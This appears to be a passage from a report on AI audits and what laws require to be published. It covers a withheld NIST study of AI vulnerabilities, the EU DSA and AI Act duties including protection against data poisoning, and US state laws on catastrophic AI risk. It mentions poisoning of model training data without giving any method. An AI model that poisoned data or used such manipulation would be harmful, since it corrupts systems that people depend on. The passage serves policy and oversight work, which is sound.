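The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises an investigation by Wired. Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. There is strong evidence that the report was finished and never published, but the explanation for withholding it depends on unnamed sources. In July 2025 the new administration's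 AI plan called for the same sort of exercise.

The public learned about the work from journalists in August 2025. Outside testers can guard against this by insisting on the right to publish their findings after a fixed period, as the pymetrics auditors did.

### What other laws make public

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring full publication. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They have to publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it, together with their response, but can remove confidential information and details that would weaken security. The audit covers the company's duty to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, so it can include bias. It could also include poisoned data, as a form of deliberate manipulation of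 the service. The Act doesn't require tests of moral judgement.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools, to examine their training data for bias and protect it from poisoning. Most of the evidence goes to regulators, as do the reports of serious incidents that the Act requires, and the public sees little more than an entry in a register. Developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training data. An auditor might use it to decide which sources to suspect, but not to establish whether anyone poisoned them. The EU has been revising the timetable for high-risk systems, so an auditor should check which duties already apply.

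American state laws on the most capable models focus instead on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines these as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and a description of the role of any outside evaluators. They must also report serious incidents to the state, which will publish anonymised summaries. New York's RAISE Act will require similar published plans from January 2027, with incident reports to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

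These state laws would not require anyone to publish an audit of a biased résumé filter or of the hospital chatbot's advice about the patient's sister. SB 53 would apply to a poisoned model only if the model could contribute to a catastrophe or a serious safety incident. For most of the audits described here, the contract therefore still determines what the public sees.
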